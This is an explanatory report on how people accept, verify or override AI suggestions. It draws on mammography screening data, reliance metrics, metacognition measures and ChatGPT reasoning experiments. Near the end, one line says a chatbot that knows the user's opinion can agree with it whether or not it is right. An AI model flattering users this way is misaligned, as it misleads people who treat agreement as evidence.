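# How people decide whether to accept, verify or override AI suggestions

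## The choice to accept, verify or override

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system offers a suggestion and a person makes the final decision. A suggestion is any output the person can act on, such as an answer, a forecast, a diagnosis, a piece of code or a proposed action. The person can accept it as it stands, verify it by gathering more evidence before deciding, or override it by acting differently. Psychologists, computer scientists and engineers study how people make this choice and how good the resulting decisions are.

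In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently, and if either sees something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall her for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women through this programme. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used an AI system that includes a "safety net". The radiologist reads the scan first. If she judges it unsuspicious but the AI has scored it as highly suspicious, an alert marks the suspect region, and she must accept or reject the alert. Radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times. They accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The other 1,156 times they kept to their own reading, and nobody yet knew how often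 they were right, because finding out takes two to three years of follow-up.

Verification is harder to see in those counts. A radiologist who gets the alert can enlarge the marked region and look again. Many probably did, since the median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net cases, against 30 seconds for scans on which the AI gave no confident verdict, though the safety-net cases may also just be harder. Whether a response counts as acceptance or verification also depends on whose decision is being described. A reader who changes the verdict to "suspicious" is accepting the suggestion, but for the screening programme that change is a request for more evidence, and the conference decided against a recall in about half of these cases.

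People can also accept a suggestion in part or decline to answer. A forecaster who starts at 30% and sees the AI's 70% may settle on 45%, and a programmer may keep half of the suggested code. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* (2026), which is about assessing employees, lists modifying the advice alongside accepting, verifying and rejecting it. People decline by saying "I don't know" or leaving the case to someone else. Asking a colleague counts as verifying if the asker still decides, and as declining if the colleague does. An experiment that requires a final yes or no from everyone records neither partial acceptance nor declining.

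### Doing the task and judging the result

By the time the alert appears, the radiologist has read the scan and formed some sense of how sure she is. The reading is first-order work, and how often she gets it right is her first-order performance. Her confidence is a second-order judgement, which means a judgement about whether a first-order answer is right.

The usual account of how these levels connect comes from research on memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided thinking into an object-level, where remembering or classifying happens, and a meta-level, which holds a running model of the object-level. Monitoring carries information up to update that model, and control carries information down to start, continue or stop an object-level activity. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking. A person who only speaks learns nothing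 about the other end, so a system that controls anything also needs to monitor it. In an everyday example from Koriat (2000), a feeling of knowing signals that a piece of information is somewhere in memory and worth searching for, and that feeling guides what the person does next.

In this scheme, monitoring need not be accurate. Nelson and Narens treat people as imperfect judges of their own minds, whose judgments matter because people act on them. In one of their experiments, college students studied each item until they were sure they would recall it on a test, but then recalled only 49% of the items. The students had stopped when they felt sure, as instructed, but that feeling came far too early. Researchers have several measures of how accurate such feelings are, and the differences between them matter later in this report.

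### When a machine does part of the work

Nelson and Narens had in mind a person supervising her own memory. When a person considers an AI suggestion, the AI has already done some of the first-order work. *Framing, Judging, Steering* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026), a proposal for teaching students to reason with AI, keeps the two levels but places the object-level outside the person, so the student's meta-level supervises the process by which the AI generates its output. Judging that output is monitoring, and telling the AI what to fix is control. Unlike someone monitoring her own memory, the student has the added burden of judging a source whose competence differs from her own and is hidden from her.

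Someone who has done a piece of work knows where she hesitated and where she guessed, but she has no such memories of the AI's work. She sees only the result, perhaps with a confidence score, and has to judge its reliability from how it reads, the system's record if she knows it, and whether it agrees with her own answer. Her choice depends on comparing the two answers, so doubt about her own is a poor reason to accept the AI's if she has better reason to doubt the AI's.

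Apartsin and Aperstein add that control can be no better than the monitoring behind it, because people cannot correct a flaw they have not noticed. This is nearly a truism. They also claim, more ambitiously, that judging an output and steering the AI are separate skills, but so far they have tested this only on simulated learners, with language models generating and grading the answers.

Users have to do more with a system that writes text or code than with an alert on a mammogram. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kewenig and colleagues, 2023) compares the user to a manager who delegates work to a team. Someone writing an email to a senior colleague can adopt the right tone without spelling it out, but if she asks an AI to write it, she has to notice that tone matters and say so before she sees any output, and she may have to break the job into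 parts. Then she has to evaluate the result. If it is poor, the fault may lie in her instructions, the settings, chance variation between outputs or the limits of the system, and she has no obvious way to tell which. She also has to decide whether to use the AI for the task at all, which requires a fair idea of how well she would do without it. Overall, her work shifts from producing things to evaluating them.

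Tankelevitch and colleagues build their argument from other people's findings, and much of the evidence on confidence at the time came from systems that classify or predict. In a chess study they cite, players' confidence in themselves predicted whether they relied on the AI, but their confidence in the AI did not. The paper also cites reasoning experiments without AI, in which people settled for less confidence in an answer the longer a problem took, even when they could say "I don't know". The paper leaves open whether this carries over to checking AI drafts. If it does, people will check long drafts least carefully, even though those contain the most to check.

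Students may rarely check what chatbots tell them. Apartsin and Aperstein cite an analysis of 16,851 exchanges between university students and ChatGPT, in which about 4% contained an explicit attempt to verify the output and about 2.5% contained a correction. Chat logs miss any checking that students did in a textbook or in their heads. In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) conjecture that over many conversations, a fluent, agreeable chatbot can make people more confident and readier to act without giving them better grounds for either. People would then verify less and less without noticing.

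### Trust and reliance

Engineers met these problems in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the field its terms. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead operators to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is neglect or underuse, commonly caused by false alarms. Abuse is the automation of a function by designers and managers without regard to the effect on human performance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of misuse and disuse. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground, because its navigation system had malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. In this older work the automation typically runs continuously and the operator decides when to step in, whereas studies of AI advice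 mostly present one suggestion at a time.

Lee and See also distinguished trust from reliance, as most later authors do. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which trust guides but does not determine. An operator may trust the automation but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

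Studies of AI advice show that trust and reliance can change independently. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a paper on personalised AI assistance, cites an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, though the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice. It cites another in which reliance rose under complexity and uncertainty while trust did not change. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did with the advice.

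### Over-reliance, under-reliance and appropriate reliance

Most experiments score reliance by asking whether the AI was right and whether the person followed it.

| | Person follows the suggestion | Person does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance is what older work called "misuse", applied to a single suggestion. One explanation for it is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough scrutiny. The table has no cell for verification because it scores only the final decision. It also omits the person's own first answer, and including that would increase the number of cells from four to eight.

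Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that the table judges a choice by its outcome. It therefore doesn't separate a person's mistaken beliefs about how often the AI is right from her mistakes in deciding whether to follow it in a particular case, given what she can see. As an invented example, suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 70 of them. If she has no way to tell which 70, the best she can do is follow the AI every time and get 70 right, but the table counts the other 30 as over-reliance. If she instead follows it on a random 70, she gets 58 right, 12 fewer than by always following it. Yet her reliance looks balanced in the table, with 21 cases of over-reliance and 21 of under-reliance.

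Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance as a rate, counted only over disagreements:

reliance = Pr(final decision matches the AI, given that the AI's answer differs from the person's own)

They compare this rate with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. A person over-relies if her rate is higher and under-relies if it is lower. Any loss that would remain at the ideal rate comes from following the AI on the wrong cases, and they call this discrimination loss. In the example, if some visible cue had marked the AI's 30 errors, the ideal rate would have been 70%. The person who followed a random 70 would then have matched the ideal rate and still got 42 questions wrong, all through poor discrimination. Her behaviour is the same with or without the cue, but without it she needs to follow the AI more often, while with it she needs to learn to read the cue. To apply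 this definition, somebody has to work out what the ideal decision-maker could have known, which is hard in a clinic, though easy in an invented example.

The table also gives all errors equal weight. In the German study, 8,032 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal still went to a conference because a reader was suspicious, and 20 of those women turned out to have cancer. (Some of these readers were not using the AI viewer and had not seen the tag.) Nearly all such overrides count as under-reliance in the table, but a screening programme may reasonably think that finding the 20 cancers justified the extra conferences. Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoffs, so a missed cancer can weigh more than a needless conference.

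### How experiments capture the choice

To calculate a rate over the cases where a person and the AI disagree, researchers need to know what the person would have answered alone, and most experimental designs do not record that. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2023) sort the designs by when the advice appears: with the problem, after the person has answered, on request, or after a delay.

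In the answer-first design, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system, the person answers before seeing the AI's suggestion. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical trial, in which the participant reads a profile of someone, makes a yes-or-no prediction and rates her confidence from 1 to 7. She then sees the AI's prediction with an explanation, and gives a new prediction and confidence rating. The researcher can see whether she switched, in which direction, and how her confidence changed. Only this design shows these changes for each case. A separate group working without AI gives an average for unaided performance, but doesn't show what this participant would have predicted for this profile.

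Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice changes how they use it. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts along with the image (the at-once group), and eight gave provisional answers first (the answer-first group). The answer-first group revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, equal to about 5% of their initial disagreements with the AI. When the AI flagged a finding, the at-once group reported it 71% of the time and the answer-first group 65%. On findings about which radiologists normally agree, the at-once group was slightly more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). The at-once group also wanted a colleague's opinion more often when they saw something the AI had not flagged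 (11% of such cases against 6%). With so few participants these gaps are uncertain, but together they suggest that people who have already committed to an answer give less weight to the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong.

The German radiologists also answered before seeing the AI's alert, and they accepted it 48% of the time. Differences in study design probably explain much of the gap. The German alert appeared only when the AI scored a scan as highly suspicious, marked the suspicious area, and required a response about a real patient. The veterinary radiologists saw flags that were correct only about half the time, and no dog's treatment depended on their answers. The revision rate in one answer-first study is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in another.

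Showing the AI's suggestion immediately is closer to how people use most AI tools, but it makes agreement ambiguous. A radiologist who reports what the AI flagged may have followed it or may have seen the same thing herself. In *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) criticize research for mostly asking for independent answers when practice mostly does not. They propose a statistical model that infers reliance, which can't be observed directly, from factors such as the person's confidence and the AI's. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the model's assumptions.

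Only on-demand designs show whether people want the advice at all. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, a set of three preregistered experiments, compared advice shown immediately, advice shown on request, and advice shown only when it contradicted the participant's first decision. When people can choose, however, those who ask for advice, and the cases they ask about, differ from the rest. In a large study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists could decide scan by scan whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the scans tagged as normal and then switched to their ordinary software for the others, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. As a result, the scans read without AI contained more cancers to begin with, and the researchers had to replace their planned analysis with one that corrected for the difference.

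## How well people know when they are right

When an AI's suggestion contradicts their own answer, people usually cannot look up which is right, so they go by how sure they feel. If they feel sure, they keep their answer. If they have doubts, they may look again, take the AI's answer or say "I don't know". Confidence thus connects monitoring, the process of judging one's own answer, to control, the choice of what to do next.

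*Knowing (Not) to Know*, a paper in *Information Systems Research* that reports two experiments, describes how people judge whether they are right. They cannot compare their answer with the truth, so they rely on cues, such as how quickly the answer came to mind, how familiar the problem seems and whether anything about it feels off. Judgments based on these cues are better than chance, but a false answer can also come to mind quickly if the person has heard it often.

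People's confidence may be too high or too low overall, which is called poor calibration, or they may be about as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones, which is called poor metacognitive sensitivity. Either problem can lead people to check the wrong things, but the remedies differ, and many studies of AI assistance measure only one of them.

### Calibration and sensitivity

Suppose someone answers 100 questions and says after each one whether her confidence is high or low. She gets 70 right.

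| | High confidence | Low confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answers** | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| **Wrong answers** | 9 | 21 | 30 |

Her type 2 hit rate, the share of her right answers on which she was confident, is 56/70 = 0.80. Her type 2 false-alarm rate, the same share for her wrong answers, is 9/30 = 0.30. The names come from signal detection theory, a set of methods for measuring how well people tell two things apart, in which first-order answers are called type 1 and second-order judgements type 2.

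A type 2 ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic") plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis. With two levels of confidence there is only one point to plot, here at 0.30 across and 0.80 up, and straight lines join it to the bottom-left and top-right corners. The area under those lines is

area = (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate) / 2 = (1 + 0.80 − 0.30) / 2 = 0.75

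When people rate their confidence from 1 to 4, a researcher can draw a type 2 ROC curve for each person by counting ratings of 2 and above as high, then 3 and above, then only 4. Each cutoff gives one point, which plots the share of right answers with high confidence against the share of wrong answers with high confidence. The area under the curve is the chance that the person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An area of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and an area of 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

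If she checks the 35 answers in which she had low confidence, she will review 21 of her 30 errors, compared with an expected 10 or 11 if she checked 35 answers at random.

Another person also gets 70 right but says "70% sure" after every question. He is perfectly calibrated, because his average confidence matches his accuracy. But his area is 0.5, and he has no way to pick out the answers that need help.

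A person can also be poorly calibrated but good at telling her right answers from her wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, imagine a person who gets 60% of her answers right, and who says "90% sure" whenever she is right and "80% sure" whenever she is wrong. Her average confidence is 86%, far too high, yet her area is 1. If she checks only answers on which she is less than 75% sure, she will check nothing, but raising that threshold to 85% would let her find every error. Changing the threshold can make up for poor calibration, but no threshold would help the man who always says 70%.

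Some popular scores blend the two. The Brier score, which meteorologists use to grade forecasts, is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = O + C − R

O depends only on how often the person is right. C is her calibration error, the squared gap between her stated and actual accuracy at each level of confidence. R is resolution, which is large when her accuracy differs a lot between levels of confidence. Fleming and Lau's imaginary person can identify all her errors, but she scores 0.24 + 0.262 − 0.24 = 0.262. That is worse than the 0.24 she would have scored by saying "60% sure" every time, which would have identified none of her errors.

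### Separating self-knowledge from skill

The area is a good measure of how well a person can choose which answers to check, but a poor measure of self-knowledge, because it rises with skill. Someone who guesses coin tosses will be right about half the time, but only by luck, so even perfect self-knowledge couldn't help her tell her right guesses from her wrong ones. In the simplest signal detection model, with two equally likely options and equally hard questions, a person who judges her own answers ideally has an area of about 0.67 if she gets 70% right and about 0.80 if she gets 84% right. This is a problem for research on AI, because AI help changes how often people are right and so could change the area without changing anyone's self-knowledge.

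Maniscalco and Lau (2012) turned this limit into a measure. They start from d′ ("d-prime"), the usual measure of type 1 skill:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The rates here are type 1 rates, such as the shares of cancerous and healthy scans that a radiologist flags as suspicious. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A radiologist who flags 84% of cancerous scans and 16% of healthy ones has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2. One who flags both kinds at the same rate has a d′ of 0.

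For any d′, the model predicts the type 2 ROC curve of an ideal self-judge, whose confidence uses all the evidence behind her answers. A higher d′ gives a higher curve. The researcher finds the predicted curve that best fits a person's actual confidence ratings and reads off the d′ that belongs to it. That number is meta-d′, the skill an ideal self-judge would need to produce those ratings. Dividing it by the person's real skill gives her metacognitive efficiency:

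efficiency = meta-d′ / d′

A ratio of 1 means that a person judges whether they are right as well as their skill at the task allows. At 0.7, according to Fleming and Lau, they lose 30% of the evidence used in their decisions when they judge how confident to be.

Suppose an experienced radiologist has a d′ of 2 and a trainee has a d′ of 1, but both have a meta-d′ of 1. They can pick out their own errors about equally well, so their doubts would be about equally useful for deciding which readings to double-check. But the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.5 for the experienced radiologist and 1 for the trainee. The experienced radiologist could get better at spotting her errors by paying more attention to her doubts, whereas the trainee would have to get better at reading scans.

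The ratio becomes erratic when d′ is close to zero, and it cannot show why someone's efficiency is low. Her confidence may draw on noisier evidence than her answer, or her standard for "very sure" may change from one case to the next. The method also assumes that questions are roughly equal in difficulty. If the 100 questions in the example each had two options, the area of 0.75 would exceed the ideal of 0.67. People can exceed the ideal when a test mixes easy and hard questions, because they can judge whether many of their answers are right just by noticing which questions were easy.

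Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six large datasets. The area depended strongly on task performance, and the ratio only weakly. When he lowered confidence on some right answers and raised it on some wrong ones, all 17 measures fell, as valid measures should. But the measures are noisy. When he changed the confidence on 2% of the answers, the average drop was only a third of the measures' ordinary fluctuation with 50 answers at a time, and about equal to it with 400. Most measures also gave quite different scores when the same people came back another day. In the AI studies below, each participant judged between 4 and 80 cases, so the averages over many people are much more trustworthy than any individual's score.

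### Self-monitoring with an AI at hand

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, each shown beside a ChatGPT window running GPT-4o. Participants had to send at least one prompt before answering. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and at the end they estimated how many they had got right. The paper, *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, is better known by its later title, *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*.

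Participants using AI averaged 12.98 right answers, against 9.45 in an earlier sample of 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without it. But on average they thought they had got 16.50 right. Their average confidence was only slightly higher on right answers (82) than on wrong ones (77), and the average area under the ROC curve was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

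When Fernandes and colleagues fitted both samples with the same statistical model, overconfidence was about twice as large with ChatGPT as in the earlier sample. Because the samples came from different studies, ChatGPT may not have caused the difference. A second study therefore recruited its own group without AI. It also told all participants that accurate self-estimates would earn a bonus.

| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
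|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Own estimate | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Average confidence when right | 86 | 78 |
| Average confidence when wrong | 83 | 73 |
| Area under the type 2 ROC curve | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The extra overconfidence disappeared when researchers used a proper comparison group. People with and without ChatGPT both overestimated their scores by almost four questions. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people in the group without AI but only 5 of the 250 in the other, mostly for finishing too fast. If anything, this should have made the group without AI look more careful, yet its members overestimated themselves just as much.

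The equal areas are harder to interpret. People with ChatGPT got 67% of the problems right and people without it got 49%. Since the area tends to rise with accuracy, the group with ChatGPT would be expected to have the larger one. They may have made poorer use of the evidence they had, but much of that evidence came from ChatGPT, and a person who copies a correct answer gains accuracy without the hesitations and hunches that would help her judge it. The study did not calculate meta-d′, and the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ would be hard to interpret here because d′ would reflect ChatGPT's skill as well as the person's.

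The overestimate is also partly an error about ChatGPT. In the first study, participants guessed that ChatGPT alone would get 17.7 problems right, but it averaged 13.65. Someone who mostly copies ChatGPT and thinks it is almost always right will also think her own score is high. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would presumably solve many more of these problems. A user who estimated 17 might then underestimate her score, while knowing no more about which of her answers were wrong.

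Participants who said they understood AI technology well overestimated themselves more. The correlation was 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation between people. In the second study, these participants were also slightly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work with AI. However, the literacy scores were self-ratings, and people who rate themselves generously on one questionnaire probably do so on others. This alone could produce a correlation of that size.

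Fernandes and colleagues also looked for the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which low scorers overestimate themselves the most. Using their model, they found it among people working alone but not among people using ChatGPT. In the raw scores, though, the bottom quarter of ChatGPT users still overestimated themselves by more than the top quarter did. ChatGPT also narrowed the range of most people's scores, leaving less difference in skill to misjudge. The researchers acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware of how well they did.

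Inflated self-estimates and poor insight may have different causes. *Skill and self-knowledge* describes earlier work on movement and memory tasks in which unskilled people had less insight into their performance, but this did not seem to be why they overrated themselves. Fleming and Lau warn that a single overall self-rating cannot separate inflated self-estimates from poor insight. Someone who scored poorly but says she got 17 out of 20 may be reluctant to admit her score or unaware of her errors, and only her confidence in each answer can show which.

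### When half the guidance is wrong

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) found a much lower figure in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*. They showed 295 people 80 faces, half photographs and half computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction of whether it was real. Participants believed the predictions came from either an AI or other people, but the researchers had written them all and made half of them wrong. Participants decided whether each face was real and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

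Average meta-d′ was 0.09 in the group with "human" guidance and 0.13 in the group with "AI" guidance, while average d′ was 0.94 and 0.87. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives efficiencies of about 0.10 and 0.15, so participants' confidence reflected only a tenth to a seventh of the evidence behind their decisions. Pearson and colleagues call this "fair insight", correctly noting that meta-d′ was above zero and that more confident answers were more often right. But a person whose confidence is such a weak guide to accuracy would have great difficulty choosing which faces to look at again.

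The ratios need some caution because the study does not report them and defines d′ unusually. It counts a right answer as a hit when the guidance was also right, and a wrong answer as a false alarm when the guidance was also wrong. In both cases the participant followed the guidance, so this d′ measures how well people told good guidance from bad. They did this moderately well, following 30 of the 40 correct predictions and 17 of the 40 incorrect ones. If the study calculated meta-d′ from the usual division into real and computer-generated faces, its meta-d′ and d′ are not strictly comparable. But overall accuracy was 66%, which implies an ordinary d′ of about 0.8, so the efficiency would still be low.

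Participants also misjudged how much they had relied on the guidance. Those who said they always used it agreed with it on about 50 of the 80 faces. Someone who ignored it would have agreed on about 40, because half of it was wrong. People may therefore be sincerely mistaken about whether they relied on an AI.

These results don't show that guidance harmed self-monitoring, because the researchers had no meta-d′ for an unguided group. They compared only accuracy, which was about the same as that of unguided people in an earlier study. People may simply have little insight into how well they tell real faces from good fakes, with or without guidance. The "AI" label made no visible difference to this insight, since the confidence intervals for the two meta-d′ values overlap almost completely.

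### Lower confidence or better insight

If people are overconfident, almost anything that makes them less sure will improve their calibration, whether or not it helps them tell their right judgments from their wrong ones. This matters for two attempts to improve self-monitoring.

In the first experiment of *Knowing (Not) to Know*, 149 German estate agents had to predict the listing prices of four apartments. For each apartment, they could predict the price themselves or delegate to an AI without first seeing its prediction. Half of them first studied charts of how features such as living space raised or lowered the AI's predictions on average. Everyone then estimated how often their own predictions would fall within 10% of the listing price.

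Agents who saw no charts expected to succeed 54.2% of the time and succeeded 10.8% of the time. Agents who saw the charts expected 43.7% and achieved 14.4%. The charts group therefore overestimated itself by 29.3 percentage points instead of 43.3, mostly because its expectations were lower. The difference in success rates was not statistically significant. Agents who saw the charts also delegated more often (54% of cases against 41%), and their average error on the apartments they kept was about €290,000 instead of €478,000. The charts did not improve predictions on apartments that agents had decided to keep before seeing any details, so the researchers argue that agents had become better at choosing which ones to keep.

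The experiment could not measure that ability directly because the agents gave only one overall confidence estimate. The AI was also far more accurate than they were, so even doubting themselves indiscriminately would have improved the combined result. In the second experiment, finance and insurance workers (200 recruited, 152 analysed) therefore gave their confidence for each case. They judged whether each of 30 borrowers had repaid a loan, and could again delegate to an AI. The explanations cut the average overestimate from 11.8 points to 4.2.

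To see whether the explanations helped people tell when they were likely to be right, the researchers sorted the loans by how accurately people in an earlier test had judged them. The explanations lowered confidence from 67.5% to 61.0% on the hard loans, which people in the earlier test had judged correctly 46% of the time, and from 69.8% to 66.2% on the easy loans, which they had judged correctly 80% of the time. The gap in confidence between easy and hard loans therefore grew from about 2 points to 5, compared with a 34-point gap in accuracy. The explanations made confidence slightly more sensitive to accuracy, but mostly they lowered confidence in general, including on loans that people usually judged well.

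Confidence fell mainly among participants who thought the AI's reasoning differed from their own, and hardly changed among those who thought it was similar. This would make sense if the explanations drew attention to something a person had overlooked. But the researchers asked about similarity after showing the explanations, and compared each subgroup with the whole control group. The people who noticed a difference may therefore have been unlike the others before they saw the explanations.

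Telling people about their overconfidence seems to have less effect. In the first study in *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 128 people predicted from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 20 predictions without AI and learned after each one whether they had been right and whether their confidence had matched the result. Cau and Spano then classed participants as overconfident if their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by more than 5 points. By this standard, 116 were overconfident, 11 were well calibrated and one was underconfident.

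A 5-point margin is very narrow for a 20-question test, where one lucky guess moves the score by that much. At the group's accuracy of 61%, even someone whose confidence was exactly right in the long run would land inside the margin only about a third of the time. The study therefore probably understates how many people are well calibrated. But chance would push people out on both sides equally, so it cannot explain why 116 people fell on one side and one on the other.

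In the second study, 159 people received the same feedback plus a summary of their calibration, and then made 20 more predictions. People who answered first and then saw an AI's prediction became more accurate and better calibrated, while those who continued without AI improved on neither measure. Cau and Spano measured calibration by expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The AI's confidence was well calibrated, and people moved their own confidence towards it. They could therefore score better by adopting the AI's numbers, without getting better at judging when they themselves were right. An overconfident AI might have made their calibration worse.

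### Damage or an old weakness

People were poor judges of their own answers long before they had AI. Fleming and Lau quote the psychologist Henmon, who concluded in the early twentieth century that confidence and accuracy go together on the whole, but that confidence "is not a reliable index of accuracy". The same was true of the people without ChatGPT in Fernandes and colleagues' second study, and of Cau and Spano's participants before they encountered any AI. Poor calibration therefore seems to be an old weakness rather than one caused by AI. It is still unclear whether AI lowers people's efficiency, meaning their insight relative to what their evidence allows.

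Not knowing when you are right is an old weakness, but it can matter more when you can use an AI. In the worked example, the woman and the man who is always 70% sure both get 70 of 100 questions right when they work alone, so her better self-knowledge makes no difference to the score. Suppose each can now hand 35 questions to an AI that gets 80% of any batch right. If she hands over the 35 on which her confidence was low, she ends up with 84 right answers. He has to pick his 35 at random and ends up with 73 or 74, fewer than the 80 he would get by leaving everything to the AI.

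To find out whether AI makes people worse at knowing when they are right, researchers need to randomly assign some people to work without it, then have everyone answer the same questions and rate their confidence in each answer. The experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know* gave everyone access to an AI and varied only the explanations, so they show only the effect of the explanations. Fernandes and colleagues' second study did include people without AI, but they were much less accurate than those with it, which makes it hard to compare how well each group's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. One solution is to use an AI that is about as good as the participants, so that it raises their scores only a little. Another is to give the group without AI easier questions until both groups are right equally often, though the groups would then be answering different questions.

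Researchers can separate people's confidence in their own reasoning from their confidence in the AI's by having them answer and rate their confidence before seeing the AI's suggestion, then rate it again afterward. A single final rating given with ChatGPT open mixes the two. If only the second rating is a poor guide to whether people are right, they have trouble judging the AI or combining its answer with their own. If the first rating also becomes less informative as they get used to having help, that would suggest the help has damaged their ability to judge their own reasoning.

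The most direct way to test whether AI help weakens people's monitoring of their own answers is to have them work without it again. Schneider (2025), in *Human Metacognition in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, proposes an experiment based on the assumption that this weakening carries over to later decisions that do not involve AI. Everyone could first answer alone, then practise, half with an AI and half without, and finally answer alone again. If AI help weakens monitoring, the people who practised with it should become worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. If it only exposes an existing weakness, the two groups should finish about level.

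Cau and Spano cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence moved towards an AI's and stayed there after they went back to deciding alone. This is a lasting change in calibration, which could help or harm depending on how confident the AI was. A drop in sensitivity would be more worrying, because people cannot correct it by becoming generally more cautious. It would also be harder to detect. Rahnev's results suggest that each person would need to answer several hundred questions in each round to show whether their own self-monitoring had changed, although a large experiment could detect a change in the average with fewer questions per person.

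## How people judge whether an AI suggestion is right

People have to judge how far to trust the AI's answer as well as their own. They judge the AI's answer by cues: whether the AI agrees with them, how well it has done before, how sure it sounds, how well it writes, what reasons it gives and whether it cites sources.

A cue helps people judge an AI suggestion only if it appears at different rates in right and wrong suggestions. If an AI writes a fluent explanation for 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones, fluency doesn't help a reader tell them apart. Suppose instead that a quarter of its wrong answers contain a contradiction and none of its right ones do. A contradiction then shows that an answer is wrong, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that it is right. If the answer initially had a 50% chance of being right, finding no contradiction raises that chance to only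 57%.

### Agreement with one's own answer

When a person and an AI make their mistakes independently, their agreement is good evidence that they are right. Suppose a woman gets 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, an AI gets 80% right, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 62% of the questions and be right on 90% of those. Where they disagree, the AI will be right 63% of the time.

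If she and the AI share misconceptions, 15 of the AI's 20 errors in every hundred questions might fall among her 30. They will then agree on 80 questions but be right on only 81% of those, hardly better than the AI's 80% alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that real AI systems' judgments correlate with people's to some degree, and that many experiments use simulated AIs that lack this correlation. A chatbot that knows the user's opinion can also agree with it whether or not it is right, and then the agreement is no evidence for the opinion.

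### Testing the AI on questions one is sure of

People often have to judge an AI's general reliability without learning the right answers. According to *Three Challenges*, they can check whether the AI agrees with them in cases where they feel sure of their own answer. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, call this the "agreement-in-confidence" hypothesis, in which people give more weight to each agreement the surer they were beforehand. Their hypothesis was about human advisors, but people seem to treat machines similarly. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when people knew nothing about a model's performance, their reliance on it depended on how often it agreed with them when they felt confident. The effect changed once they learned the model's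 overall performance.

This method treats a person's confident answers as an answer key. Let p be the share of those answers that are right and a the AI's accuracy on the same yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, then

agreement rate = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

| Share of her confident answers that are right | Agreement with an AI that is right 60% of the time | Agreement with an AI that is right 90% of the time |
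|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59% | 86% |
| 70% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 46% | 34% |

A person can compare AIs on questions with two possible answers by checking how often each AI agrees with the answers she is confident about. If most of her confident answers are right, the better AI agrees with her more often. If only half are right, every AI agrees with her half the time, and she can't tell which is better. If fewer than half are right, the better AI agrees with her less often and looks worse.

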